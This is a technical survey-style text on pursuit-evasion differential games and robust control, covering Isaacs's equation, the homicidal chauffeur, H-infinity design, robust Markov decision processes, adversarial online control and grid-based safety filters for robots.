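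Patra, Jha and Hota (2026) point out in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* that bang-bang steering can wear out the actuator, because measurement noise near a switching point can make the command flip rapidly between its extremes.

### Guarding a target

Isaacs solved one kind of blocking game with simple geometry. An attacker, here the controlled agent, starts at (0, 4) and a defender starts at (3, 1). Both have the same top speed and can change direction instantly. The attacker's target is a segment of the line y = 0, and the defender stops the attacker by reaching the attacker's position.

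The attacker's distance from the point (x, 0) is √(x² + 16), and the defender's is √((x − 3)² + 1). Comparing the squares shows that the attacker is closer exactly when x < −1. Over the whole plane, the line y = x + 1 separates the points closer to the attacker from those closer to the defender.

If the target stretches from x = -2 to x = 4, the attacker wins by running straight to (-2, 0), which is 4.47 units from the attacker and 5.10 from the defender. The defender cannot intercept the attacker on the way, because the whole route lies on the attacker's side of the boundary.

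If the target runs only from x = 0 to x = 4, the defender can always protect it. The players start as mirror images across the boundary, and the defender can stay the attacker's mirror image by moving at velocity (b, a), which is the same speed, whenever the attacker moves at (a, b). The two then meet wherever the attacker reaches the boundary. For example, if the attacker runs straight down toward (0, 0), the defender runs straight left and they meet at (0, 1). This strategy works whatever the attacker plans, as long as the attacker stays within its top speed.

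An attacker that cannot win may still want to get as close to the target as possible. The boundary comes nearest to the target at F = (-0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the target's end and 3.54 from each player, so both should run to F. To check this against Isaacs's equation, let m be the distance between the boundary and the target. The players are 4.24 apart, and differentiating m shows that the attacker lowers it by 3.54/4.24 = 0.83 per unit travelled toward F, the fastest rate in any direction. The defender raises m at the same rate by running toward F, so the two effects cancel, which satisfies the equation for a game with no running reward. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) verifies the corresponding strategies for every convex target.

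If the target is not convex, two points on the boundary may be equally close to it, and the defender may run toward the wrong one. According to *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021), this kind of ambiguity can be especially harmful in target guarding.

When the defender is faster, the circle in that title replaces the straight boundary and encloses the points that the attacker can reach first. If the attacker in this example moves at half the defender's speed, the only points it can reach first are those within 2.83 of (-1, 5). The lowest of these is 2.17 above the line y = 0, so the attacker cannot reach a target anywhere on that line. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) gives a strategy that combines direct pursuit with guarding. With it, the defender captures the attacker inside the initial circle or within any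 chosen small distance of that circle, without knowing the attacker's plan.

### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's best-known game, a car tries to run down a pedestrian on open ground. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes the game as a publishable stand-in for military problems.

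Take the car's speed and its smallest turning radius as 1. The pedestrian, here the controlled agent, has speed μ below 1, and the car captures it at distance l. The two positions and the car's heading make five coordinates, but only the pedestrian's position as seen from the car matters. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, place the car at the origin, facing along the positive y-axis. If u is the pedestrian's direction relative to the car's and d is the steering, from -1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the motion is

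x' = −y d + μ sin u and y' = x d − 1 + μ cos u.

The −1 is the car's own forward motion. The terms with d appear because everything around a car that turns right swings to the left, and distant objects swing faster. With V as the time to capture, Isaacs's equation becomes

1 − V_y + μ|∇V| − |x V_y − y V_x| = 0.

The pedestrian runs in the direction in which V rises fastest. The car steers fully right or left according to the sign of x V_y − y V_x, and goes straight when that quantity is zero. If the pedestrian is directly ahead, both go straight and V = (y − l)/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.5 and l = 0.2, a pedestrian who starts 5 units ahead is caught after 9.6 units of time.

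A pedestrian to one side is harder to catch. Let φ be the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the pedestrian. Steering has no immediate effect on the distance between them, and if the pedestrian runs directly away, that distance shrinks at the rate cos φ − μ. At μ = 0.5, the car can therefore force the distance to shrink only when the pedestrian is within 60 degrees of straight ahead. The car can force a capture only on this front arc of the capture circle.

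Isaacs traced a path backward from each end of the arc. Each path forms a barrier, a curve that neither player can force the state across in its own favour. On a barrier with normal vector n, optimal play by both sides gives n·f = 0, so the state slides along it. Working backward for a time τ from the right-hand end, with the car steering fully right, the barrier is

x = 1 − cos τ + (l − μτ) sin(φ₀ + τ), y = sin τ + (l − μτ) cos(φ₀ + τ),

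where cos φ₀ = μ. It comes closest to the line straight ahead of the car at τ = arcsin μ, where x = l + 1 − √(1 − μ²) − μ arcsin μ.

If this x is positive, the right-hand barrier and its mirror image on the left never meet. A pedestrian beside the car can dodge at first, but the car can drive away, turn round and approach again through the gap. If x is negative, the barriers cross in front of the car and enclose a region. A pedestrian who starts outside it can escape forever by stepping aside each time the car comes close. The car can thus force a capture from every starting position when

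l > √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1.

| Pedestrian's speed (car = 1) | Capture distance needed, in turning radii | For a turning radius of 6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.03 m |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.27 m |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.77 m |
| 0.7 | 0.257 | 1.54 m |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 2.66 m |

Mahapatra and colleagues assume μ² + l² < 1 and state that capture then takes a finite time, but this condition does not guarantee capture. For example, μ = 0.5 and l = 0.1 satisfy it, but at that μ, guaranteed capture requires l to be above about 0.128.

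The full solution is complicated even where capture is certain. The time to capture jumps at the barrier, because a pedestrian just beyond it forces the car to take a long detour. Weintraub and colleagues credit Antony Merz's doctoral thesis with the definitive analysis, which added two new types of special line to those Isaacs had found. Coates remarks in *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game* that authors often refer to the game although its complete solution is not readily available.

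A designer can give up some performance for a simpler rule. Patra and colleagues steer the car at the turn rate

(v sin α)/ρ + kα,

where v is its speed, ρ the distance to the pedestrian, α the angle by which the car is off target, and k a constant. The first term cancels the effect of the car's own motion on α, and the second reduces what remains. For suitable k, they prove that this rule captures any slower pedestrian in finite time with continuous steering that stays within its limit. It doesn't need the pedestrian's current speed or direction. If the pedestrian's top speed is below a ceiling computed from the car's own parameters, it doesn't need that either.

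The simpler rule has a narrower guarantee. At μ = 0.5, the proof's conditions on k can hold only if the capture distance exceeds about 2.57 turning radii, about 20 times the 0.128 turning radii that optimal steering needs. The rule may still work at shorter distances, but the proof does not cover them.

### Hidden positions force random play

In the games so far, both players see the whole state. Isaacs also posed a game in which a monster hunts a princess in a dark room. Both know the room's shape, but neither sees the other until the monster comes within a small capture distance. The princess wants to survive as long as possible on average.

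It is easiest to see why the monster should randomise when the room is a corridor of length 1. The monster moves at speed 1, and the princess can move as fast as she likes but cannot pass it. If the monster always sweeps from the left end, she can wait at the right end and survive until time 1. If it picks its starting end by tossing a coin, her best response is to wait in the middle until just before it arrives, then dash to one end. She is then equally likely to run into the monster at time 0.5 or to last until time 1, so she survives for 0.75 on average. A more elaborate random search lowers that average by about 8.6%, to roughly 0.69.

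Shmuel Gal solved the princess and monster game for general rooms in the late 1970s. In his solution, the princess goes to a random place, stays there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, and then goes to another random place. The monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles, searches one at random, and repeats.

Isaacs's equation does not apply directly here, because V(t, x) assumes that both players can base their actions on x. A player who cannot see the other can use only a probability distribution over the other's position, and that distribution depends on the other's strategy. Simple vehicles and separate actions are therefore not enough to make deterministic play optimal unless the players can also see each other.

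### What the equation means at a kink

The derivation of Isaacs's equation assumed that V is differentiable, but it often isn't, even in simple games. Suppose an object is on a line at position x, between −1 and 1. The opponent pushes it with velocity d, at a speed of up to 2, and wants it past either end quickly. The controlled agent pushes it with velocity u, at a speed of up to 1, to delay that. Since x' = u + d, Isaacs's equation for the remaining time V is 1 + |V'| − 2|V'| = 0, where V' is the slope of V, so |V'| = 1. Under optimal play the object moves toward the nearer end at a net speed of 1, so V(x) = 1 − |x|. This function has a kink at x = 0, where the opponent does equally well pushing either way.

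Game theorists call a set of points where a player has two equally good choices a dispersal line. The homicidal chauffeur game has one far behind the car, where turning left and turning right are equally good. *The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree* finds another in a game where an evader tries to leave a pursuer's detection range. Curves of equal escape time have a sharp corner on that line because the evader can choose between two mirror-image goals.

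Requiring the equation to hold everywhere except at kinks does not determine a unique solution. For example, the function W(x) = min(|x|, 1 − |x|) is also zero at both ends and has slope 1 or −1 except at three points. But W(0) = 0 would mean that the game is over when the object is in the middle.

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions found a test that excludes such false solutions. It uses the equation in the form |V'| − 1 = 0 and compares V at each point with smooth functions that touch it there. If a smooth function φ touches V from above, |φ'| − 1 must be at most zero at that point, and if φ touches from below, it must be at least zero. Smooth curves can touch the peak of 1 − |x| only from above, with slopes between -1 and 1, so the peak meets the first condition. A horizontal line touches the valley of W at x = 0 from below, with slope 0, so W violates the second. The test suits the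 game because optimal play must reduce the remaining time, and at the bottom of a valley every move increases it.

A continuous function that passes the test at every point is a viscosity solution. The name comes from adding a small smoothing term to the equation, like friction in a fluid, and letting it shrink to zero. Souganidis (1983), in *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, credits Crandall and Lions with finding the correct notion of a generalised solution. Lawrence C. Evans and Souganidis applied it to differential games in a 1984 paper.

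The resulting theorem, as Bernhard states it, supplies much of what Isaacs had left out. Under Isaacs's condition and suitable regularity assumptions, the game has a value, and that value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of the equation. The proof uses "nonanticipative" strategies, which may respond to the opponent's past and present actions but not to future actions. These strategies avoid a problem with bang-bang play, where a policy's jumps between actions as the state changes can leave the equations of motion with no solution or more than one. *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs Equations* proves related results for systems with random noise.

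The theorem assumes that paths cross the boundary of the terminal set instead of grazing it, so it does not cover the homicidal chauffeur game, whose barriers begin where paths graze the capture circle. The value can jump across these barriers, so no continuous function can describe it there, and the barriers need separate analysis.

### How far exact solutions reach

An exact solution identifies the winner and the quantity that decides the contest. In the Lady in the Lake game, a swimmer in a circular lake tries to reach the shore before a faster runner on the bank can meet her. Near the centre, her angular speed can exceed the runner's, so she can reach a point directly opposite the runner. She then swims to the shore in a straight line and escapes if her speed is more than about 0.217 times the runner's. *Complete Solution of the Lady in the Lake Scenario* (2024) derives the barrier for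 this game, on which the runner always moves at full speed. Simulated chases cannot establish such a threshold, because either player might have a better strategy than those simulated.

These answers hold only for the stated dynamics. Mahapatra and colleagues let the pedestrian choose between two speeds while the car must estimate the pedestrian's top speed from what it observes. They prove that hiding the top speed does not help the pedestrian from some starting positions, where the car's optimal play is to turn and then drive straight whatever the pedestrian's top speed. From other positions, they find numerically that the pedestrian survives longer by walking slowly at first and speeding up later. A car that uses the exact solution for the slower speed it has observed is then assuming too low a top speed.

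The number of state variables is a tighter limit. With one controller, Pontryagin's maximum principle lets an engineer examine a single path at a time. Bernhard explains that games lack an equivalent, because ∇V can jump along an optimal path at places that can be found only by computing the surrounding paths. The solver must construct the whole field of paths, which he considers practical only up to three or four dimensions. Two cars on open ground need three variables, two for relative position and one for relative heading. A standard drone model has twelve, so two drones have 24 before any simplification.

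Some larger games, including linear-quadratic games and some with simple motion, avoid this limit because of their special structure. *Construction of the Barrier for Reach-Avoid Differential Games in Three-Dimensional Space* (Yan, Shi and Zhong, 2019) gives a closed-form barrier for three pursuers guarding a plane against one evader of equal speed. The four players' positions have twelve coordinates in total, but the players can turn instantly, so the solution depends mostly on straight-line distances, as it did for the attacker at (0, 4).

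More often, researchers look for games that reduce to a plane. *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer* (2026) reduces a game in which an evader tries to leave the field of view of a car that can reverse to two coordinates and two parameters. Small solved games are also useful for testing numerical solvers, which approximate the same equation. For example, *HJ-Gauss* (2026) checks its computed barrier against Merz's exact solution for two cars.

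## Guarantees for linear and finite models when the opponent is unknown

Exact solutions of pursuit games are rare beyond four state variables, except for linear systems with quadratic costs. If a linear model describes two drones well enough, the value function for their 24 state variables is a quadratic form with 300 coefficients, which standard software can compute. Models with finitely many states and actions also have a worst-case theory. In both settings, a designer who knows the opponent's limits can prove a bound on performance without knowing its plan.

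### H-infinity control as a game

H-infinity control limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances. With one state and one input, the output energy is the integral of x² + u² over time, and the disturbance energy is the integral of d². The designer picks a number γ and looks for a controller that, starting from x = 0, keeps the output energy to at most γ² times the disturbance energy, whatever d is. (Control engineers call γ the attenuation level. It has nothing to do with the discount factor, which has the same symbol.)

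This is a zero-sum game in which the controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises,

∫ (x² + u² − γ²d²) dt.

The last term penalizes the opponent's effort, so the game needs no other limit on the opponent's strength. When the system starts at x = 0, the opponent can always get a payoff of zero by doing nothing. If it can never get more, the controller has met the target. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard wrote a textbook based on this game, and *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) applies the same approach to discrete-time systems.

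Take the system x' = x + u + d. Left alone, x doubles about every 0.7 units of time. Suppose the value function is V = Px² for some positive number P. Isaacs's equation is then

0 = min over u of max over d of [ x² + u² − γ²d² + 2Px(x + u + d) ].

The best actions are u = −Px and d = Px/γ², and substituting them gives

(1 − 1/γ²)P² − 2P − 1 = 0.

This is a Riccati equation, the quadratic equation that replaces Isaacs's equation in linear-quadratic games. As γ tends to infinity, the growing penalty on disturbances drives the worst disturbance to zero, and the solution approaches that of ordinary optimal control, with P = 1 + √2 and u = -2.41x. With γ² = 2, P = 2 + √6 and u = -4.45x. The worst disturbance is then d = 2.22x, which pushes the state away from zero.

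The proof that this controller works takes one line of algebra. If P solves the Riccati equation, then for any u and d,

d/dt(Px²) + x² + u² − γ²d² = (u + Px)² − γ²(d − Px/γ²)².

Setting u = −Px makes the first squared term zero, and the second can only lower the right-hand side. Integrating from x = 0 then shows that the output energy never exceeds γ² times the disturbance energy. This bound holds however the opponent picks d, even if it knows the controller and observes the state.

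### What the guarantee costs

For any controller u = −kx with k above 1, the worst disturbance for this system is a long, constant push. A push of d = 1 holds the state at 1/(k − 1), so the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy approaches (1 + k²)/(k − 1)². Designing for γ² = 2 lowers this ratio from 3.41 to 1.75, but it raises the output energy of returning from x = 1 with no disturbance by 25%, from 2.41 to 3.02.

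| Design | Controller | Worst energy ratio | Undisturbed cost from x = 1 | Reaction d = cx that destabilises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal control | u = -2.41x | 3.41 | 2.41 | c above 1.41 |
| γ² = 2 | u = -4.45x | 1.75 | 3.02 | c above 3.45 |
| γ² = 1.5 | u = -6.46x | 1.43 | 3.92 | c above 5.46 |
| γ² = 1.1 | u = -22.5x | 1.10 | 11.8 | c above 21.5 |

The last column describes an opponent that reacts to the state. If d = 2x, the state grows under ordinary optimal control, because x' = x − 2.41x + 2x = 0.59x. It shrinks under the controller designed for γ² = 2.

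No controller can get γ below 1. An opponent that knows the controller can cancel its action by setting d = −u, which leaves x' = x. The integrand of the game becomes x² + (1 − γ²)u², which is at least x² when γ is below 1, so the opponent's payoff grows without limit once x is not zero. From x = 0 the opponent needs a short push first, but this reduces its payoff by only a finite amount. Linear controllers can bring γ as close to 1 as the designer likes, but getting closer requires ever larger gains.

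Real motors cannot supply those gains. If |u| can be at most 1, then once x exceeds 1 no controller can bring it back, even without an opponent. The linear proof does not account for such limits, and an energy bound does not by itself keep a robot away from a wall. Both problems concern safe sets, which usually have to be computed numerically for nonlinear systems.

Larger linear systems have a similar threshold for γ. Doyle and colleagues (1989) give the standard test for controllers that receive only noisy measurements in *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*. A controller at level γ exists exactly when two Riccati equations have suitable positive solutions whose product has its largest eigenvalue below γ². Broadly, one equation is for control and the other is for estimating the state. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching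 and H∞ Constraint* (2026) extends the theory to systems that switch randomly between modes, and warns that there may be no controller for these systems either if γ is set too low.

In discrete time, the threshold on γ depends on whether the controller sees the current disturbance before acting. In *Competitive Control* (2021), a controller that sees only past disturbances exists at a given γ only if an extra condition holds.

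The Riccati equation does not apply to nonlinear systems, so *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) and *Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (2020) return to Isaacs's equation, which is hard to solve in high dimensions. Training the two players in turn is not an easy alternative, because it can destabilise even a linear system.

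### Finite models with uncertain probabilities

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a given set. A fictional opponent, called nature, picks the worst member of that set. The idea dates from 1973, but *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the most common version to papers from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

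Suppose that nature can choose the probabilities in each state separately. Let P_s list the probabilities of moving from state s to each next state s' under each action, and let D_s be the set of allowed lists. With γ as the discount factor again, the worst-case value satisfies

v(s) = max over p of min over P_s in D_s of Σ_u p(u) Σ_s' P_s(s' | u) [ r(s, u, s') + γ v(s') ],

where p is a probability distribution over the controlled agent's actions. The designer can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it a hundredfold.

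This assumption has two versions. In the first, as *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) explains, nature chooses separately for every state and action, so it sees the agent's action first. In the second, nature chooses once per state and must commit before seeing the action. The runner's game is worth 0 to the runner under the first version and 1/2 under the second, and only the second can require the agent to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, whereas ordinary decision processes with whole-number inputs never require irrational answers.

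### Why nature chooses separately in each state

The problem is solvable under the assumption of separate choices, which means that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary decision process in which its "action" in each state is a list of probabilities. Standard algorithms can solve this process to find how badly nature can make the policy do.

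When the choices are linked, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a map of cities joined by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 whenever it is in its home city, so nature tries to keep it away as long as possible. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of entering any city must add up to 1, which links the choices. Nature's best result is to send the agent through every city exactly once before it returns home. Evaluating the policy therefore requires finding out whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

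The agent may also benefit from learning if nature must stick to one choice. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 while the other never does. Nature decides at the start which is which. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, which earns 2.37 when γ = 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin only for its first action and then remembers which one works earns 4.29. If nature may also make both actions succeed half the time, there is nothing to learn and the worst-case value falls back to 2.37. The theorem that some memoryless policy is optimal therefore requires nature's set of choices to be convex (to contain every mixture of its members) as well as separate across states.

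Applying these results to a robot requires dividing its continuous state space into cells. Using ten values for each of a drone's twelve state variables gives a trillion cells. The guarantee then holds for the finite model, and it extends to the drone only if nature's set is large enough to include the discretization errors.

### Making the worst case less extreme

Letting nature make each choice separately can make it unrealistically strong. Suppose a drone passes two gaps on a day when the wind blows steadily from the left or from the right. A left wind causes a loss of 1 at the first gap, and a right wind causes a loss of 1 at the second. The true worst loss is 1, but if nature can choose the wind separately at each gap, it can inflict a loss of 2. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) makes this objection for any system whose transition probabilities depend on common causes. It models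 those causes as a small number of factors and lets nature vary the factors instead. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that a policy's worst case can still be evaluated efficiently with this structure.

A designer can also fit the set to data. If a set built from observations contains the true probabilities 95% of the time, then the computed worst-case return is a valid lower bound at least 95% of the time. For linear systems, *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) lets the opponent choose a probability distribution for the disturbance instead of the disturbance itself. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, and it limits how much the opponent's choice can differ from past data. This method suits wind better than a rival, who can behave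 normally while the designer collects data and differently afterwards.

*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) measures the caution of an H-infinity controller by comparing it with a clairvoyant controller that knows every future disturbance. The H-infinity controller's extra cost is at most k₁g + k₂g², where k₁ and k₂ are constants and g is the size of the difference between the actual disturbance and the worst case the controller had planned for. The paper also studies a controller that trusts a forecast of the disturbance. The bound on this controller's extra cost grows with the square of the forecast error, and is lower than the H-infinity bound when the error equals g. Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not establish which controller has the lower cost in a given case, but they give a designer with good forecasts a reason to use them.

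### Regret and the disturbances that occurred

In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) call H-infinity methods "overly pessimistic" and propose a controller that adapts as disturbances arrive, so it can become less cautious when they are mild. They judge it by its regret, which is its total cost minus the cost of the best fixed linear controller in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than time, the controller eventually does about as well per step as the best fixed one.

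The system is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where A and B are known matrices and w(t) is the disturbance. At each step, an adversary chooses w(t), within a fixed size limit, and a convex cost.

It is hard to learn the gain of a linear controller directly, because the cost is not convex in the gain. With x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) and u = −kx, for instance, the state after three steps from zero is w(2) + (1 − k)w(1) + (1 − k)²w(0), and higher powers of k appear with every further step. Agarwal and colleagues instead make the action depend on past disturbances:

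u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

The gain K is fixed and the controller learns only the matrices M. It can work out each past disturbance from the states and actions, since w(t−1) = x(t) − Ax(t−1) − Bu(t−1). In the example, with K = 1 and a single M, the next state is w(t) + Mw(t−1). This is linear in M, so a convex cost is also convex in M and gradient descent can find the best M. In a steady wind of w = 1, gradient descent would move M toward −1, which cancels the wind and brings the state to zero. A controller of the form u = −kx leaves the state at 1/k in that wind.

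Over T steps, the regret is at most a constant times GW²√T log T, where W bounds the size of the disturbances and G bounds how steep the costs are. The average regret per step therefore tends to zero. The number of past disturbances the controller uses grows only with log T, because the effect of each disturbance on a stable system fades over time. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduces the growth in regret from roughly √T to a power of log T when the costs are quadratic and known in advance.

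These results compare the controller only with linear policies whose responses to disturbances die out at a common rate, and they require one feedback law that stabilises the whole state. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) aims to remove these assumptions. It gives a system for which low regret is possible although no feedback law stabilises the whole state. It also studies which linear systems and policy classes allow regret to grow more slowly than time, and what determines the best rate.

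### When the blocker reacts to the state

Regret compares controllers on the disturbances that occurred, which assumes the opponent would have made the same pushes against any controller. That is reasonable for wind but not for a blocker. In the earlier example, x' = x + u + d, suppose a blocker pushes with d = 2x, up to a maximum strength of 1. If the state starts slightly to the right of zero under ordinary optimal control, u = -2.41x, it grows until the blocker reaches full strength, then settles at x = 0.71. The controller then incurs a loss of 3.41 per unit of time indefinitely.

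A comparison in hindsight understates the benefit of switching to u = -4.45x because it holds the blocker's pushes fixed. Against the recorded push of d = 1, that controller would have incurred a cost of 1.75 per unit of time, about half the cost of the controller actually used. If it had been in use, the state would have shrunk toward zero, the blocker's pushes would have shrunk with it, and the long-run cost would have been zero.

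An algorithm with low regret may still do well against such a blocker, but the regret bound does not guarantee it. The H-infinity bound does apply, because its proof allows d to depend on the state. It also implies that the state returns to zero whenever the blocker's energy stays below a fixed fraction of the output energy, equal to one divided by the worst energy ratio. For u = -4.45x this fraction is 0.57, and the blocker with d = 2x uses only 0.19, so the state returns to zero.

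Policy regret is a stricter measure that accounts for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that learning is hard by this measure in general, but possible, with regret growing as √T, if the opponent remembers a limited number of the learner's past policies and responds similarly to similar policies. The paper leaves open whether weaker conditions would be enough, and some steps of its algorithms are too slow for practical use.

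### Limits on learning against an arbitrary opponent

In finite Markov games, researchers usually study K episodes of H steps each. The strongest goal in common use is for the learner to do as well as the fixed policy that would have done best against the sequence of policies the opponent used. Because the comparison replays the opponent's policies rather than its pushes, it includes how the opponent would have reacted within an episode, but not how its policy would have changed between episodes.

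Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that this goal can take exponentially long when the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. The regret can be as large as a constant times the smaller of √(2^H K) and K, even with two states and two actions at each step. Their proof constructs a game that works like a combination lock. The learner earns a reward only by getting all H binary choices right, and the opponent scrambles the states so that they reveal nothing, so the learner must in effect try 2^H combinations. At 100 control steps per second, half a second of motion has 50 steps and about 10^15 combinations.

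A learner that sees the opponent's actions may still need exponentially many episodes to learn. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves this for two kinds of opponent. One follows a single fixed policy but remembers the episode so far, and the other picks at random among H memoryless policies. In both cases the learner faces a partially observable process, because the opponent's memory or choice of policy is hidden. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can achieve regret of order √K against the best memoryless policy. The computation can still be intractable, even when the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies.

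In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, for a closely related problem in which an adversary fixes new transition probabilities for every episode in advance. Over K episodes, it is √((SA)^H K), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions at each step and H is the number of steps per episode. With two states, two actions and ten steps, regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes for roughly the first 76 million. They also showed that the best fixed policy may need memory, because early states can reveal which probabilities the adversary chose.

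All these bounds concern the worst opponent the model allows. A heavy defender cannot arbitrarily change a runner's position at every step, so a real contest may be much easier to learn. But any proof of fast learning must rely on a restriction of this kind, because no such proof exists for arbitrary opponents.

The learner can instead aim for the minimax value, although this gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. Tian and colleagues gave an algorithm whose total shortfall from the minimax value over K episodes grows at most as K^(2/3), even when the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* introduced a stricter benchmark, which computes the minimax value as if the opponent could use only the behaviour it showed. Against a fixed opponent, this benchmark equals the return of a best response, and the paper's algorithm achieves a shortfall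 of order √K. Its guarantee weakens to K^(2/3) when the opponent changes a lot.

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier methods were slow because they estimate the value of each state from past experience, which an opponent can make misleading. For example, if the opponent causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000, the running average of the loss is still only 0.01 at the end. Forgetting old data faster fixes this lag but makes the estimates noisier.

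The paper's algorithm achieves a shortfall of order √K against any opponent, including one that knows the algorithm and sees the learner's policy before each episode but cannot predict the learner's random choices. The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. However, the algorithm must keep a weight for every candidate table of state values. With ten states, five steps per episode and 1,000 episodes, the paper's upper limit on the number of tables is about 10^37. Whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate is an open question.

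## Numerical computation of worst-case safe regions

An H-infinity bound does not account for motor limits or walls, so engineers handle these by computing a safe set, the set of states from which the controlled agent can avoid failure against any allowed opponent. For most nonlinear systems, a computer has to find this set by working backward from the failure states.

### Working backward from failure

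Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, such as a collision, with l(x) zero or negative once failure has occurred. For a contest of K steps, the worst-case value is

V(x, k) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k+1) ), with V(x, K) = l(x).

The max and min are those of Isaacs's equation, in discrete time. The outer minimum makes failure permanent, so a robot that hits a wall and bounces off still counts as having failed. V(x, k) is the largest margin that the controlled agent can guarantee to maintain from step k to the end. The state is safe if this value is positive, and the opponent can force a failure if it is zero or negative.

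Suppose the earlier system x' = x + u + d has u limited to between -1 and 1 and d to between -0.5 and 0.5, and failure means |x| ≥ 2. Then l(x) = 2 − |x|, and a time step of 0.1 moves x to x + 0.1(x + u + d). At x = 1.9, the best action is u = -1 and the worst disturbance is d = 0.5, which together move the state to 2.04. One step before the end, V at x = 1.9 is therefore -0.04, so the state is unsafe even though |x| is still below 2.

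The safe set shrinks as the contest gets longer. For one step, it contains the states with |x| below 1.86. This bound falls to 1.08 for ten steps, 0.72 for twenty and 0.51 for fifty. It approaches 0.5, where the agent's advantage over the disturbance cancels the system's drift away from zero. A computation that stops too early therefore gives a safe set that is too large. If the disturbance were as strong as the agent, no state would stay safe forever.

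### Overriding a task policy

A safety filter lets a task policy control the robot and overrides it only when necessary. The simplest kind checks the worst state that the task policy's action could lead to. If V is at least zero there, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it applies a fallback policy that maximises the worst-case V. In the example, if x = 0.45 and the task policy chooses u = 0, the worst disturbance would move the state to 0.545, which is outside the lasting safe set, so the filter switches to u = -1.

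That correction is harsher than necessary, since any u up to -0.45 would keep the state inside. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that picks the action closest to the task policy's while limiting how much V can drop in one step. Both filters keep the robot safe from every state in the safe set when V is exact, but their results can differ greatly when V is approximate. In a simulation of a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, a learned disturbance pushed anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the paper's filter. Oh and colleagues explain that the switching filter acts at the last moment, when a small error in V is enough to cause a fall. It also flipped rapidly between the two policies, which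 often stopped the robot from moving forward.

### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The standard numerical method (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) stores V at the points of a grid and updates every point backward in time. In a common test problem, Air3D, one aircraft avoids another, and three variables describe their relative position and heading. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) solves it with 81 grid points per variable. Each added variable multiplies the number of points by 81, so this resolution quickly becomes impossible.

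| State variables | Grid points at 81 per variable | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 531,441 | 2.1 megabytes |
| 4 | 43 million | 172 megabytes |
| 5 | 3.5 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| 6 | 282 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
| 13 (a quadrotor) | 6.5 × 10^24 | 26 trillion terabytes |

A grid with 41 points per variable needs only 19 gigabytes for six variables, but it blurs the boundary of the safe set. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six variables.

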